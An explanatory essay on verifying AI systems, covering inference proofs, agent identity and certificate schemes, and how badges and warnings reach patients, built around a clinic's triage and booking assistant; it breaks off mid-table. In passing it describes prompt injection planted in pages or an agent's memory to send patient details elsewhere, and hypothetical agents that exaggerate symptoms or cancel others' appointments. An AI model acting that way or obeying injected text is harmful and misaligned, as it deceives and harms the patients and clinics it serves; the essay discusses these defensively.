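Proofs for large models have recently become much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model wrote a reply. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. On one H100 GPU, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second, or a 1,024-token request in roughly nine seconds. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

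The table's figures for older systems come from *Sable* (2026), which also presents its own prover, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Sable's time is calculated from its time per parameter and token.

| Model | Parameters | Proof system | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | zkGPT | 21.8 seconds; number of tokens not stated |
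| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | FlashProve-Next, checking a sample of the calculation | 450 seconds |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | zkLLM | 388 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Sable, which does not hide the weights | About 15–24 seconds per 1,000 tokens |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, 17 billion active | FlashProve | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens |

The rows differ in hardware, text length and what each system proves, so they are more useful for seeing general progress than for ranking the systems.

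The computing is expensive, even though it takes only nine seconds. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as answering the request normally. If a reply costs the vendor a tenth of a cent in GPU time, the proof adds 7 to 9 cents. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and checking one takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The patient's phone could show the reply at once and check the proof afterwards.

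The vendor can avoid most of the cost of proofs by proving only some of its replies. It first commits to every reply, and the issuer then picks 1% of them at random for a full proof. Suppose the vendor uses a substitute model for 500 of 10,000 replies (5%). The chance that the issuer picks at least one of these is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%, and the vendor cannot produce a valid proof for any of them. Unlike a statistical test, this check doesn't depend on recognising the substitute's style. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a system called IMMACULATE that works along these lines.

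They think full proofs are best suited to audits on demand. After a missed heart attack, for instance, a regulator could require a proof for that one conversation, and the cost would be trivial compared with the harm. This would work only if the vendor had kept the records needed to produce the proof.

### What the proofs leave out

Song makes the most important technical criticism, which is that FlashProve and similar systems generate proofs for a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while providers serve models that use floating-point numbers. The two versions can produce different text when the text is long or when two tokens are almost equally likely, and an honest provider then has no valid proof for the reply it sent. A vendor could avoid this by serving the whole-number version, but the issuer would have to test that version too.

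Song's own system works with the floating-point model. It records the calculation as the model runs and proves a random sample of it, allowing for rounding. The commitment also covers hidden system prompts. But the default tolerance is large enough that a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that common forms of cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, exceed this limit. Reducing the tolerance to 10% takes about 6.6 times as much proving work. Even 10% is a lot for triage, because one changed word can reverse the advice.

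The proof software may also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's main security properties, but Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

Like attestation, these proofs also leave open whether an outside tool, such as the appointment book, returned correct information.

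### The methods compared

A statistical test is the only method here that works without the provider's cooperation. Of the methods that need it, an enclave gives users evidence about every reply with by far the least overhead, as long as they trust the hardware and the people with access to it.

| Method | Cost | What the user has to trust | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Under $1 per test for Gao and colleagues; far more to catch rare substitution | The tester and its reference, and that the provider did not spot the test | Whether the sampled replies differ detectably from the reference |
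| Repeating requests | About one extra run for each reply checked | The verifier, who needs the weights and the conversation | That the named model produced the replies checked |
| Full zero-knowledge proof | 72–94 times the GPU time of the reply, with FlashProve | The cryptography, the checking software and the issuer's record of the commitment | That the committed weights, in whole-number form, produced this reply |
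| Sampled proof of the floating-point model | 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters | The same, and that no harmful change fits within the tolerance | That most of the calculation followed the committed model and prompt |
| Secure enclave with a GPU | 3–15% lower throughput in a test by Cai and colleagues | The chip makers and everyone with physical access to the machine | That the measured software is running on a genuine chip |

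## Checking an AI agent that acts for someone else

So far, the patient or the clinic has approached the AI system and then tried to check it, but an AI agent can also approach them. Suppose a health insurer runs a booking agent that contacts the clinic's website, gives a patient's name and symptoms, and requests the earliest appointment. The relying party is now the clinic's booking software, which has perhaps a second to respond. It has no files to hash and no earlier replies to compare.

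The clinic wants to know who operates the agent, whether the patient authorised it to book for her, what software it runs, and whether anyone has assessed that software for safety. The new specifications for agents are fairly good for identifying the operator, but they offer little help in checking safety.

### An identifier for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one user's chat session, including everything said in it so far. If the user regenerates a reply, a new instance begins, because the two versions of the conversation can develop separately. If the user reloads a saved conversation, the paper tentatively suggests keeping the old identifier, since the history still affects the system's behaviour.

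The unit is a single instance because two instances of the same model can behave very differently. Their users may have given them different instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked one of them. Similarly, all Boeing 747s have a lot in common, but a mechanic needs the tail number to find a particular plane's maintenance history.

The proposed ID contains the identifier and facts about the instance, such as certifications, past incidents and the developer's description of the system. It can also link to the IDs of other agents that the instance created. If a fraudster's agent starts ten more agents to make scam calls, investigators could follow the links back to the original.

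For the clinic to rely on an ID, four conditions have to hold:

| Condition | Attack if it fails | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The ID that arrives is the one its author created | Tampering on the way | An encrypted connection |
| The named author really created it | A forged ID | The author's digital signature |
| It belongs to the instance that presents it | A borrowed ID | A signed link between the ID and the instance's messages |
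| The clinic trusts the author | A dishonest or careless author | None offered |

Chan and colleagues deliberately do not address whether the ID's author can be trusted or whether the facts in the ID are accurate. Those facts can go out of date even when the author is honest. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the system card, its description of the model, since the first release.

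### A certificate against hijacking

One of the paper's scenarios, a safety check at the moment of use, concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or message so that an AI system treats it as an instruction. The insurer's agent might have read a page with hidden instructions to collect other patients' appointment details.

In one scenario, a user is about to exchange sensitive information with someone else's agent. A third party that the user trusts, such as an auditor or the agent's deployer, scans the agent's interaction history for injected instructions while the agent is running. If the scan finds none, the third party adds a certification to the agent's ID. The user sees the certification and goes ahead with the exchange.

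This claim is much narrower than "Certified Safe AI", and it can go out of date within minutes. Suppose the agent reads 20 more web pages after the scan, and one page in 1,000 contains an injection that works. The chance that someone has hijacked the agent by the time it reaches the clinic is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

The certification should therefore identify the last message the third party scanned, so the clinic can ask for a new scan if the agent has read anything since.

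The scan also exposes the whole history to the third party. Chan and colleagues suggest that the auditor could instead test the agent's behaviour and link the results to its ID. This would reveal less, but it could miss an injection that takes effect only when the agent sees a medical record.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to other claims. They want tools to issue, check and revoke certificates for agents, and to confirm that a certificate belongs to the agent presenting it. The first column below applies their examples to the clinic.

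| Claim about the agent | Why the clinic might care | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools it can use | An agent that can only book can do less harm than one that can also make payments | The operator can add a tool later |
| How capable it is | A stronger agent may be better at manipulating the clinic's own assistant | The assessor may need logs of its behaviour |
| How much it may do without human approval | A person might catch a wrong booking | People often approve requests without reading them closely |
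| How it handles sensitive information | It has the patient's symptoms | Outsiders can't easily confirm that it deleted them |

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* recommends limiting certificates to claims that somebody can feasibly establish, which would rule out a promise that an agent will never break a safety rule. The paper also points out that a relying party can sometimes check the agent's work instead of the agent. A company that receives code from an agent can test the code. The clinic can confirm that the patient exists and the appointment slot is open, but it can't tell whether the agent has exaggerated her symptoms to get an earlier slot.

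### One booking, message by message

Two current specifications cover most of the exchange between the insurer's agent and the clinic. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) ties an agent's identity to a domain name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) defines signatures for individual requests, in a scheme known as Web Bot Auth. Both are Internet-Drafts, working papers that expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

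The clinic might use only one of the schemes, but they can work together. Before the agent contacts anyone, the insurer registers it:

1. The insurer sends a registration authority the agent's domain, booking.insurer.example, its version, 3.1.0, and the address where it runs. The authority checks that the insurer controls the domain, much as a web certificate authority does.
2. The insurer receives two certificates. One is an ordinary web certificate for the domain. The other names this version of the agent, as ans://v3.1.0.booking.insurer.example, and comes from a private authority because the rules for public web certificates forbid names of this kind.
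3. The registration authority records the registration in a transparency log, and the insurer adds a record to its domain that points to the log entry.

The booking then proceeds as follows:

4. The agent connects to the clinic. The clinic's server presents its web certificate and requests one in return. The agent presents the certificate with its versioned name and proves that it holds the matching private key.
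5. The clinic verifies this certificate against the private authority's root key. It can also look up the log entry, compare the certificate's fingerprint and confirm that the registration is still active. If the clinic has registered its own assistant, the agent can check that entry too.
6. The agent sends the booking request with three extra lines of data. One is the signature. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, when the agent signed it and when the signature expires. The third gives the web address where the insurer publishes its public keys.
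7. The clinic fetches the keys from that address, or uses a stored copy, and verifies the signature.
8. The clinic reads the agent's description, a file with details such as its operator's contact address and its purpose.
9. The clinic checks the patient's authorisation, which arrives separately as a signed token.
10. The clinic confirms the booking or refuses it.

The signature in step 6 is useful even on a connection that already identifies the agent, because many websites receive visitors through another company's servers, where the original connection ends. A signed request can pass through those servers, and the clinic can keep it as evidence.

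However, Web Bot Auth only requires the signature to cover the destination, such as clinic.example. Anyone who obtained a request signed this way could attach its signature to a different request to the same website until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. For a booking, the signature should also cover the page, the type of request and a hash of the contents, so that changing the patient's name would invalidate it. The clinic can also require a fresh random number in each signature to prevent reuse.

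A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at the insurer's address signed the covered parts. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

### The gap between declared and running software

Courtney and colleagues also consider a supplier that passes an audit and then quietly updates its model. In response, they would require a new version number, certificate and log entry for every change to an agent's software or capabilities.

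This works if the operator follows the rule. If the insurer swaps the model and keeps calling it 3.1.0, every step above still succeeds. The scheme's monitors compare the agent's domain records and description with the log, but they don't check the running software. The log therefore proves only which version the insurer declared and when. Courtney and colleagues list remote attestation and zero-knowledge proofs as future work to close this gap.

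The scheme's three levels of checking could also mislead people. Bronze means that the client checked the web certificate, Silver adds a comparison with a fingerprint in the domain's records, and Gold adds a check of the transparency log. These levels describe how thoroughly one client checked an agent's identity, so a fraudulent agent can pass at Gold if its operator registered it properly. According to the project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the scheme leaves each application to decide what an agent may do.

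### Credentials for companies and customers

A fraudster could register insurer-bookings.example and set up an agent there that passes every check of the domain, so the clinic needs to know which company controls the domain.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system of 20-character codes that identify companies and other organisations. Courtney and colleagues let an operator include its code in its registration. The codes are public, so a fraudster can enter the real insurer's code too. GLEIF's newer credential, the vLEI, is harder to misuse because it is digitally signed data linked to a key that the company controls. GLEIF approves the issuers, an issuer verifies the company, and the company can have credentials issued to people in particular roles. An insurer could use this chain to show who approved its agent.

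The patient's permission needs a different credential. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes a framework that gives agents checkable identities and records what someone has allowed them to do (KYA stands for "know your agent"). For the clinic, such a credential might read "may book one appointment for this patient before 20 December". In early demonstrations, agents made purchases while the seller verified the agent, the buyer and the buyer's permission.

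KYA-OS has three levels. The lowest works with existing login tokens, the middle one adds signed delegation and revocation, and the highest adds permanent audit records. As with Bronze and Gold, a high level indicates better identity checks and record-keeping but does not indicate that the agent is safer.

Payment companies have similar schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signed web requests to let shops recognise agents that Visa has approved. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them payment tokens to use instead of card numbers. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the customer signs a "mandate" that can state what the agent may buy and at what price. A mandate is useful evidence if the customer later disputes a purchase. A network's approval may involve some vetting of the agent's provider, but it is mainly meant to prevent payment fraud,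 so an approved agent could still book and pay for the wrong medical appointment.

### A registry based on hardware

The clinic may also want to know whether 1,000 agents belong to 1,000 patients or to one person who plans to book all the open appointments and resell them. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry that makes mass registration expensive. An agent can tie its identity to a security chip or a USB security key, and each device supports only one identity in a given part of the registry. At $30 per key, 1,000 identities would cost $30,000.

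The registry gives each agent a permanent identifier and a "trust tier". The top tier, "sovereign", requires a physical security chip, and the lowest, "declared", requires only a key stored in software. The tier measures how hard it would be to create many identities, so the clinic should not use it to judge the agent's behaviour. Drake compares the registry to "a birth certificate office, not a police department" and leaves certification to outside bodies.

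The system is at an early stage. When Drake submitted the draft in April 2026, the company's own identity service, 1id.com, had just over 20 test identities, and the email and chat services that accepted them belonged to the same company.

| Scheme | Operator | Authority to act | Software | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | Control of a domain; company identity is optional | In a separate token | The version the operator declared | Optional links to audits |
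| Web Bot Auth | Holder of a key published at a web address | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| GLEIF's vLEI | A verified company | A person's role in the company | Not covered | Not covered |
| KYA-OS, as announced | The agent and the person it acts for | Permission with stated limits | Not described | Not described |
| Payment schemes | An agent the network recognises, or a customer's signed order | Permission to pay | Not covered | At most the network's own vetting |
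| Drake's registry | A persistent agent, tied to a device in the higher tiers | Not covered | Left to separate attestation | Left to outside certifiers |

### Where a safety certificate would attach

None of these schemes requires a safety certificate, and none of the published drafts defines a specific field for one. Agent Name Service comes closest, because its description of an agent, called a Trust Card, can list claims from outside assessors. The example by Courtney and colleagues has two claims, a security audit with an expiry date and a list of software components. Each claim has a type, an issuer, a hash, a web address and a date of issue.

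The insurer could add a safety certificate from Example Assurance to this list. The clinic's software would download the certificate, check that the hash matches and then validate it as usual, starting with whether Example Assurance is an issuer the software accepts. The software must not accept an entry just because it has the right type, since entries can be self-issued, like the component list in the drafters' example, whose issuer is "self".

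The other widely discussed description is the Signature Agent Card. The May 2026 version of *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) defines fields for the agent's name, contacts, purpose, expected number of requests and public keys, but none for an assessment. The operator writes its own card, and the document recommends signing it only when it contains keys.

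| Scheme | Where the certificate could go | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | The Trust Card's list of claims | A standard claim type and a way to accredit issuers |
| Web Bot Auth | An extra line in the request, covered by the signature | An agreed name and format for the line |
| Signature Agent Card | A new field | A published specification and expert approval |
| GLEIF's vLEI and KYA-OS | A separate credential about the same company or agent | Agreed contents |
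| Payment schemes | A condition for admitting the agent | A decision by the network to require it |
| Drake's registry | A credential linked to the agent's permanent identifier | The version or configuration assessed |

The gap in the last row arises because Drake's identifiers are meant to survive software updates, which helps a clinic recognise an agent it has dealt with before. A certificate with only the permanent identifier would appear to cover every future version of the agent, so the certificate also needs the version and the hash.

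### Why the model's certificate is not enough

The insurer might attach a certificate for the underlying model instead, because the model's developer already has one. Consider three agents that all run on this certified model:

- The first has instructions to get the earliest appointment by any means, so it describes a mild headache as a sudden, severe one.
- The second has careful instructions, but its memory contains a sentence that an attacker planted last week, telling it to send every patient's details to another address.
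- The third has the same instructions and a clean memory, but it can also cancel appointments. When it finds no free one, it cancels somebody else's.

The model's certificate could be accurate in all three cases, because the problems come from what the operators and attackers added. For a similar reason, Chan and colleagues include the interaction history, available tools and memory in their definition of an agent instance.

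An assessor can test an agent's instructions and tools before release and list them in the certificate. Memory is harder to certify because it changes with use. If every new memory counted as a new version, Agent Name Service would require a new registration after each conversation. A more practical certificate would cover the agent with its instructions and tools, and state how the operator limits what can enter its memory. A scan of the memory for injected instructions, with a result valid only for a short time, could supplement the certificate.

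The clinic can deal with the third agent more reliably by having its booking system let each agent cancel only the appointments that agent has made. It then doesn't have to depend on a certificate for this.

### Tracking

An identifier that lets one clinic recognise an agent can also let several companies combine what they know about it. Chan and colleagues compare this to tracking by cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser. An agent that runs for months could reveal a lot about its user, especially if it shows the same identifier everywhere. Advertisers could target the agent, and governments could demand the user's name.

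The danger depends on who holds the key. The insurer can sign requests for all its customers with one key, so the clinic learns from the signature only that the insurer's agent has called. If a patient runs her own agent, its key identifies her. Meunier and Major therefore advise using keys that represent a company or a role and avoiding long-lived identifiers where possible, but this helps large operators much more than individuals.

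Drake proposes selective disclosure, in which the agent proves its tier without revealing its permanent identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that an intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim. Both approaches would help, but clinics that wanted to compare records could still use the patient's name and symptoms, which are in the booking request.

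### People who run their own agents

A patient with a disability might use an agent on her home computer to make phone calls and fill in forms. She may have no domain name, no company code and no permanent web address for her keys. If clinics accepted only agents with such an identifier, she would have to rent an agent from a company or do without one.

Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service that issues identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt. Drake's software-only tier would let her register without special hardware, though at the lowest tier. But under his hardware rule, a device can never move to a different identity in the same part of the registry, even after the first identity has been retired. If she bought a used computer whose chip a previous owner had registered, she could not use that chip to register her own agent there.

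The more important protection is for services to keep accepting agents without identifiers. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. A service could limit an unidentified agent's requests but should still let it in. The clinic could allow one booking per patient and a few requests per minute, which would be enough for the patient at home but too slow for someone trying to take every appointment.

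Meunier and Major also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature. Most web requests have none, so its absence doesn't show that the sender is a machine or has something to hide. Even so, Chan and colleagues worry that agents with identifiers may come to deal mainly with one another. The patient could then get worse service if her agent has no identifier, even if no clinic bans it.

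### Lent and stolen identifiers

Even when a signature stops outsiders from copying an identifier, the owner can still lend it. The insurer could let a marketing company send requests through its agent, and every signature would be genuine. Tying the key to a chip would not prevent this, because the insurer could still sign on the marketing company's behalf.

Chan and colleagues expect some owners to refuse to lend their credentials because a borrower could ruin their reputation. That is a reasonable deterrent for an insurer that clinics deal with every day, but a weak one for someone who can quickly get a new identifier. They also compare the problem to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, where the seller can correctly identify the buyer and still not know who will drink it. Limiting a credential to one patient and one appointment would reduce the damage, since a borrower could do little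 with it.

Theft is easier to fix than lending. Under Web Bot Auth, the insurer removes a stolen key from its published list, but clinics may keep accepting the key until their stored copies of the list expire, which takes one day in Meunier and Major's example. The scheme has no separate way to revoke a key, so a thief might have a day to make bookings in the insurer's name. An identifier should therefore never be the only evidence against its owner.

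### Control by registries

Whoever runs a registry can reject or remove agents. The *DRAFT Charter* for the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group warned against creating new "choke points" and barriers for newcomers. Web Bot Auth largely avoids a central registry because anyone with a secure web address can publish keys, but this also means an operator with a bad record can abandon its address and start again at another.

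Stricter entry rules for a registry make it harder to start over under a new identity, but they also give more power to the people who run the registry. Drake would divide that power among a policy body, registry operators and competing registrars, much as the domain name system does. A registrar could not permanently retire an identity on suspicion of fraud alone. The policy body would have to decide, so the choice of its members matters.

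Courtney and colleagues worry that a company running both the registration authority and the transparency log could forge entries without an independent check. They propose publishing the log's root hash on an outside ledger and letting different companies run the two parts. Publishing the hash would not expose a false registration that the company had logged from the start. Several competing registration authorities would also address the power to exclude, but the draft leaves them to future work. Until they exist, a clinic that accepts only agents registered with one authority also accepts that authority's decisions about who may book.

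## Turning the checks into a decision for the user

The insurer's booking agent can validate a certificate in the second before it sends a request. A patient who has opened the chat window because she has felt dizzy for two days can't, since validating one signed certificate takes seven steps and checking an attestation report takes several more. Software will have to do the checking for her, most likely in her browser or phone. Its makers then have to decide what to show her when a check passes, when it fails, and when there is no certificate.

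### Company names in the address bar

Browser makers have already tried a positive sign. For years, browsers showed a company's name beside the web address if the site had an Extended Validation certificate, the stricter kind. A PayPal customer was supposed to notice if "PayPal, Inc." was missing from a copy of the site.

In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues tested whether people did notice. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from a random 1% of its users and kept it for another 1%, with millions of browsers in each group. If people relied on the name, those who no longer saw it should have become more cautious. But they submitted forms on 43.49% of their visits to these sites, compared with 43.45% in the other group, and let Chrome fill in their card details about as often. Time spent on the pages and the number of files downloaded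 didn't differ significantly either.

The same team then showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some of them saw the wrong country code next to the company name, such as RU for Russia. No more than 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group remarked on it. One person who did wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." When people explained why they felt comfortable, they mostly mentioned knowing the site, seeing the padlock, or the page's simple, good design, all of which a forger can copy.

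All six researchers worked for Google, which was already planning to remove positive signs from Chrome. Slides by Thompson and colleagues show that Chrome would first display the word "Secure" beside the address, then only a padlock, and eventually nothing. But an experiment of this size would probably have detected any large effect on the behaviour it measured. It also simulated the situation that matters for a copied badge, where the fake looks right in every other way.

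Chrome moved the company name into a details panel in September 2019. Its developers objected that displaying the names had no effect and could mislead users. For example, a security researcher had registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky, unrelated to the payment company Stripe, and obtained a genuine certificate for it.

Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon in September 2023. People noticed the padlock but misread it. In a study Google's Chrome team reported in 2021, only 11% of participants could correctly say what it meant. Many thought it meant the site was trustworthy, but it concerned only the connection, and by 2023 nearly all phishing sites had one too. The clinic's green badge is a much bigger claim than a padlock, so patients will probably read even more into it.

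### What people expect of an AI label

A certification label can lead people to trust an AI system that doesn't deserve it. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about AI systems in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A label increased people's trust and their willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high. The study only described the systems to participants, so it couldn't measure misplaced trust. To measure that, researchers would have to give people an assistant that makes mistakes, show the label to only some of them, and compare how often each group follows the assistant's bad advice.

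Smaller studies explain what people think the label means. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a consultancy's summary of a research paper, describes interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. The lay users saw certification as a clear reason for trust, while the experts wanted to know how robust the process was. To prevent fraud, the experts suggested cryptographic methods and the lay users wanted strict laws and penalties. The experts also wanted a new check after each update, while the lay users preferred an annual review. Thirty interviews can't show how common these views are, but the difference over timing matters for the clinic. A patient who expects an annual review would be satisfied with a certificate from last March, even if the vendor had changed the model in April.

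The two groups largely agreed on who should certify. They preferred independent organisations and government agencies, and only one lay user supported private companies. In an online experiment by Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), consumers similarly approved of government certifiers most and preferred non-profit bodies to for-profit ones. However, several of the schemes a vendor can buy today come from private companies.

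Independence doesn't reassure everyone. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), nearly half of the people interviewed about AI labels worried that authorities could take bribes or that companies could trick the labelling system, and one said this had happened with organic food. Some also expected technical measurements on a label to overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification based on evidence the public can inspect. It cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Publishing the evidence is worthwhile, but the browser experiments suggest that very few people will look at it. Most will benefit only if journalists, researchers or their own software read it for them.

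### Four ways to show the result

| Design | What the patient sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Badge | A mark whenever the certificate is valid | Anyone can copy it, and few people notice when it is missing |
| Details panel | The whole certificate, after a tap | Almost nobody opens it |
| Warning on failure | Nothing, unless a check fails | False alarms, and a service can avoid the warning by having no certificate |
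| Refusal to connect | An error page if a check fails | It cuts people off when the check itself is wrong |

The Chrome experiment shows that people rarely open a details panel. Even when the company name was displayed, they opened the information panel on only 0.25% of page loads, and some of those clicks may have been accidental. They went on to open the certificate about once in 45,000 page loads. A panel is still easy to provide, and it is the right place for the scope line and test results, which a clinic manager or a patient's lawyer would want.

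Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings, such as a full page that interrupts the user, over passive signs that all is well. In their slides, they compare this to a car, which has a "check engine" light but no "engine OK" light. Drivers would soon stop noticing a green light that was always on.

However, if the patient's phone warns her only when a certificate fails, the clinic can avoid the warning by removing a certificate that no longer matches its assistant. Websites had a similar problem, because an attacker could steer a visitor to an unencrypted copy of a page. Browsers addressed it with a rule called HSTS, which lets a site tell the browser to accept only secure connections to it for a set period, often a year. A certified assistant could make a similar commitment, and the phone would then treat a missing certificate as a failure until the period ended. This wouldn't protect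 the patient on a first visit unless her phone came with a list of services that had made the commitment, as browsers do for HSTS.

Chrome doesn't let users click past a certificate error on a site with an HSTS rule. That strictness suits a bank, but in a clinic it could stop a patient from booking an appointment because the issuer's server was down. The phone could instead block only the risky function, replacing the symptom box with the nurse's telephone number while still letting the patient book.

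### When nine warnings in ten are false

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is with a system that differs from the certified version in a way that matters. Suppose also that the check catches 95% of these conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. As with the probes for deceptive responses, 100,000 conversations would then produce 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so about 91% of the warnings would be false.

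Even with 999 false warnings for every 95 true ones, the warning is still worth showing if talking to a bad system unwarned does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as a needless warning. At the clinic, a needless warning leads to a five-minute phone call for the patient, so the threshold is a harm equal to losing about an hour, and a missed stroke is far worse than that. For a clinic with 200 conversations a day, these rates mean about two unnecessary calls a day and one useful call about every five days.

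If one check in a hundred gave a false warning, someone who used ten certified AI services a day would see one every ten days on average, and would soon dismiss all warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt measured how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but no more than a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. Wording and layout explain some of this difference, since Firefox users clicked through only a third of their browser's insecure-connection warnings.

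Many of those connection warnings were false. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) found that harmless problems set off hundreds of millions of browser warnings a month. Problems with the user's own device or network caused more than half of the errors. For example, a clock set to the wrong date can make a valid certificate look expired.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If it is also as accurate as the first, running it on the 1,094 flagged conversations would leave about 90 true warnings and 10 false ones, and the two checks together would still catch 90% of bad systems. But a phone with the wrong date will reject the same certificate again a second later, so the second check has to use different evidence.

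It also helps to treat the failures differently, because some are much stronger evidence than others:

| What failed | What the phone does about booking | What it does about symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| The weekly status statement is a few hours late | Tries again without a message | Tries again without a message |
| A statistical test suggests a different model | Nothing; the alarm goes to the issuer | Nothing, until the issuer confirms it |
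| The scope doesn't include triage | Nothing | Shows the nurse's number instead |
| The running software doesn't match the certificate | Shows a short note | Shows the nurse's number and reports the mismatch |
| The issuer has revoked the certificate, or the signature is invalid | Shows a full-page warning | Blocks the function |

The emergency number should stay on the screen in every row, even when all the checks pass. The clinic shouldn't write these rules, since it is the one being checked. The maker of the phone or browser would have to set them, perhaps with a health authority's advice.

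### How HTTPS became normal

Most websites once had no secure connection, and no law required one. In late 2015, about 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded came over HTTPS, the web's secure protocol. By February 2020, the share was 81%, according to Let's Encrypt.

Cost was part of the explanation. Before Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, the owner of a small site usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to replace it. Let's Encrypt issued certificates for free, and software installed and renewed them. Hosting companies could then turn on HTTPS for all their customers at once, including those who had never heard of it.

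Browser makers and search engines added pressure in stages. Google began to favour HTTPS sites slightly in its search results in 2014. Chrome withheld features such as the visitor's location from insecure pages. In January 2017 it began marking insecure pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to every insecure page. By then any site owner could remove the label for free in an afternoon.

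If browsers labelled every uncertified AI assistant "Not assessed" now, nearly every assistant would carry the label, and users would learn to ignore it. Browsers could start with a narrow group, such as assistants that give medical advice, once enough of them can get a certificate.

Free certificates are harder to provide for AI systems than for websites. A website certificate authority only has to confirm that the applicant controls a domain, which a program can do in a few seconds. In early 2020 Let's Encrypt served 192 million websites on a yearly budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site. Signing, logging and renewing safety certificates could be about as cheap. Testing whether an assistant recognises a stroke can't be that cheap, because somebody has to design the cases, judge the answers and investigate the failures.

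### Who could apply the pressure, and who would pay

Operating system makers are in the strongest technical position. By default, macOS already blocks apps that Apple hasn't scanned, and a similar check for AI services would cover every browser and app on the device. It would also let a few companies that sell their own AI assistants decide which assessors to accept.

App stores can require a certificate before they list an app, but this does little if nobody verifies the claims in it. Apple has required developers to publish a label of their privacy practices since December 2020. Developers fill in the labels themselves, and within weeks *The Washington Post* found some that were false. A store's requirement also doesn't cover AI systems used outside it, such as a chat window on a clinic's website.

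Insurers have a financial reason to care about the test results. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL Solutions in 1894, when faulty wiring was costing them money. The clinic's malpractice insurer could charge less if the assistant had passed a triage test, or refuse to cover it if it had not. Companies in Utah's clinical AI trials must have malpractice cover that explicitly includes AI, or insure themselves, before they enrol a patient, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An insurer can ask for evidence that a patient would never see.

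Large public buyers could act fastest, because they need no new technology. US federal agencies generally buy cloud services only from companies that have passed an outside security assessment under a programme called FedRAMP. A public health service could similarly add a contract term requiring vendors to provide a signed certificate covering triage and to report every model change. Vendors that wanted the contract would then pay for the assessment, and smaller clinics could buy the same certified product.

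Clinics and their patients would pay most of the cost of certification through higher prices. Suppose an assessment with quarterly tests costs $60,000 a year. A vendor with 200 clinics could recover that by charging each clinic $300 a year, or three cents per conversation for a clinic with 10,000 conversations a year. A vendor with five clinics would have to charge each one $12,000. Certification could therefore drive small vendors out of the market even if their assistants were good.

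A levy on all vendors in proportion to their sales would ease this. If an independent body used the money to assign and pay assessors, vendors could also no longer shop for a lenient one the way the factories in Gujarat did. Someone with legal authority would have to impose the levy, since the vendors with the weakest products would be the least likely to volunteer. The shared parts, such as the log and the checking software, are cheap enough for browser makers and foundations to sponsor. Let's Encrypt gets most of its money this way.

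### The clinic's assistant, checked twice

The dizzy patient wants to know whether she should see a doctor today. In the table, she first tries to check the badge herself in December 2026. The clinic's manager then tries with the vendor's help, and that column assumes the vendor has an AIUC-1 certificate for a booking agent. In the last column, the patient's phone checks the badge with all the infrastructure in place.

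| Question | Patient, December 2026 | Clinic's manager, December 2026 | Patient's phone, full infrastructure |
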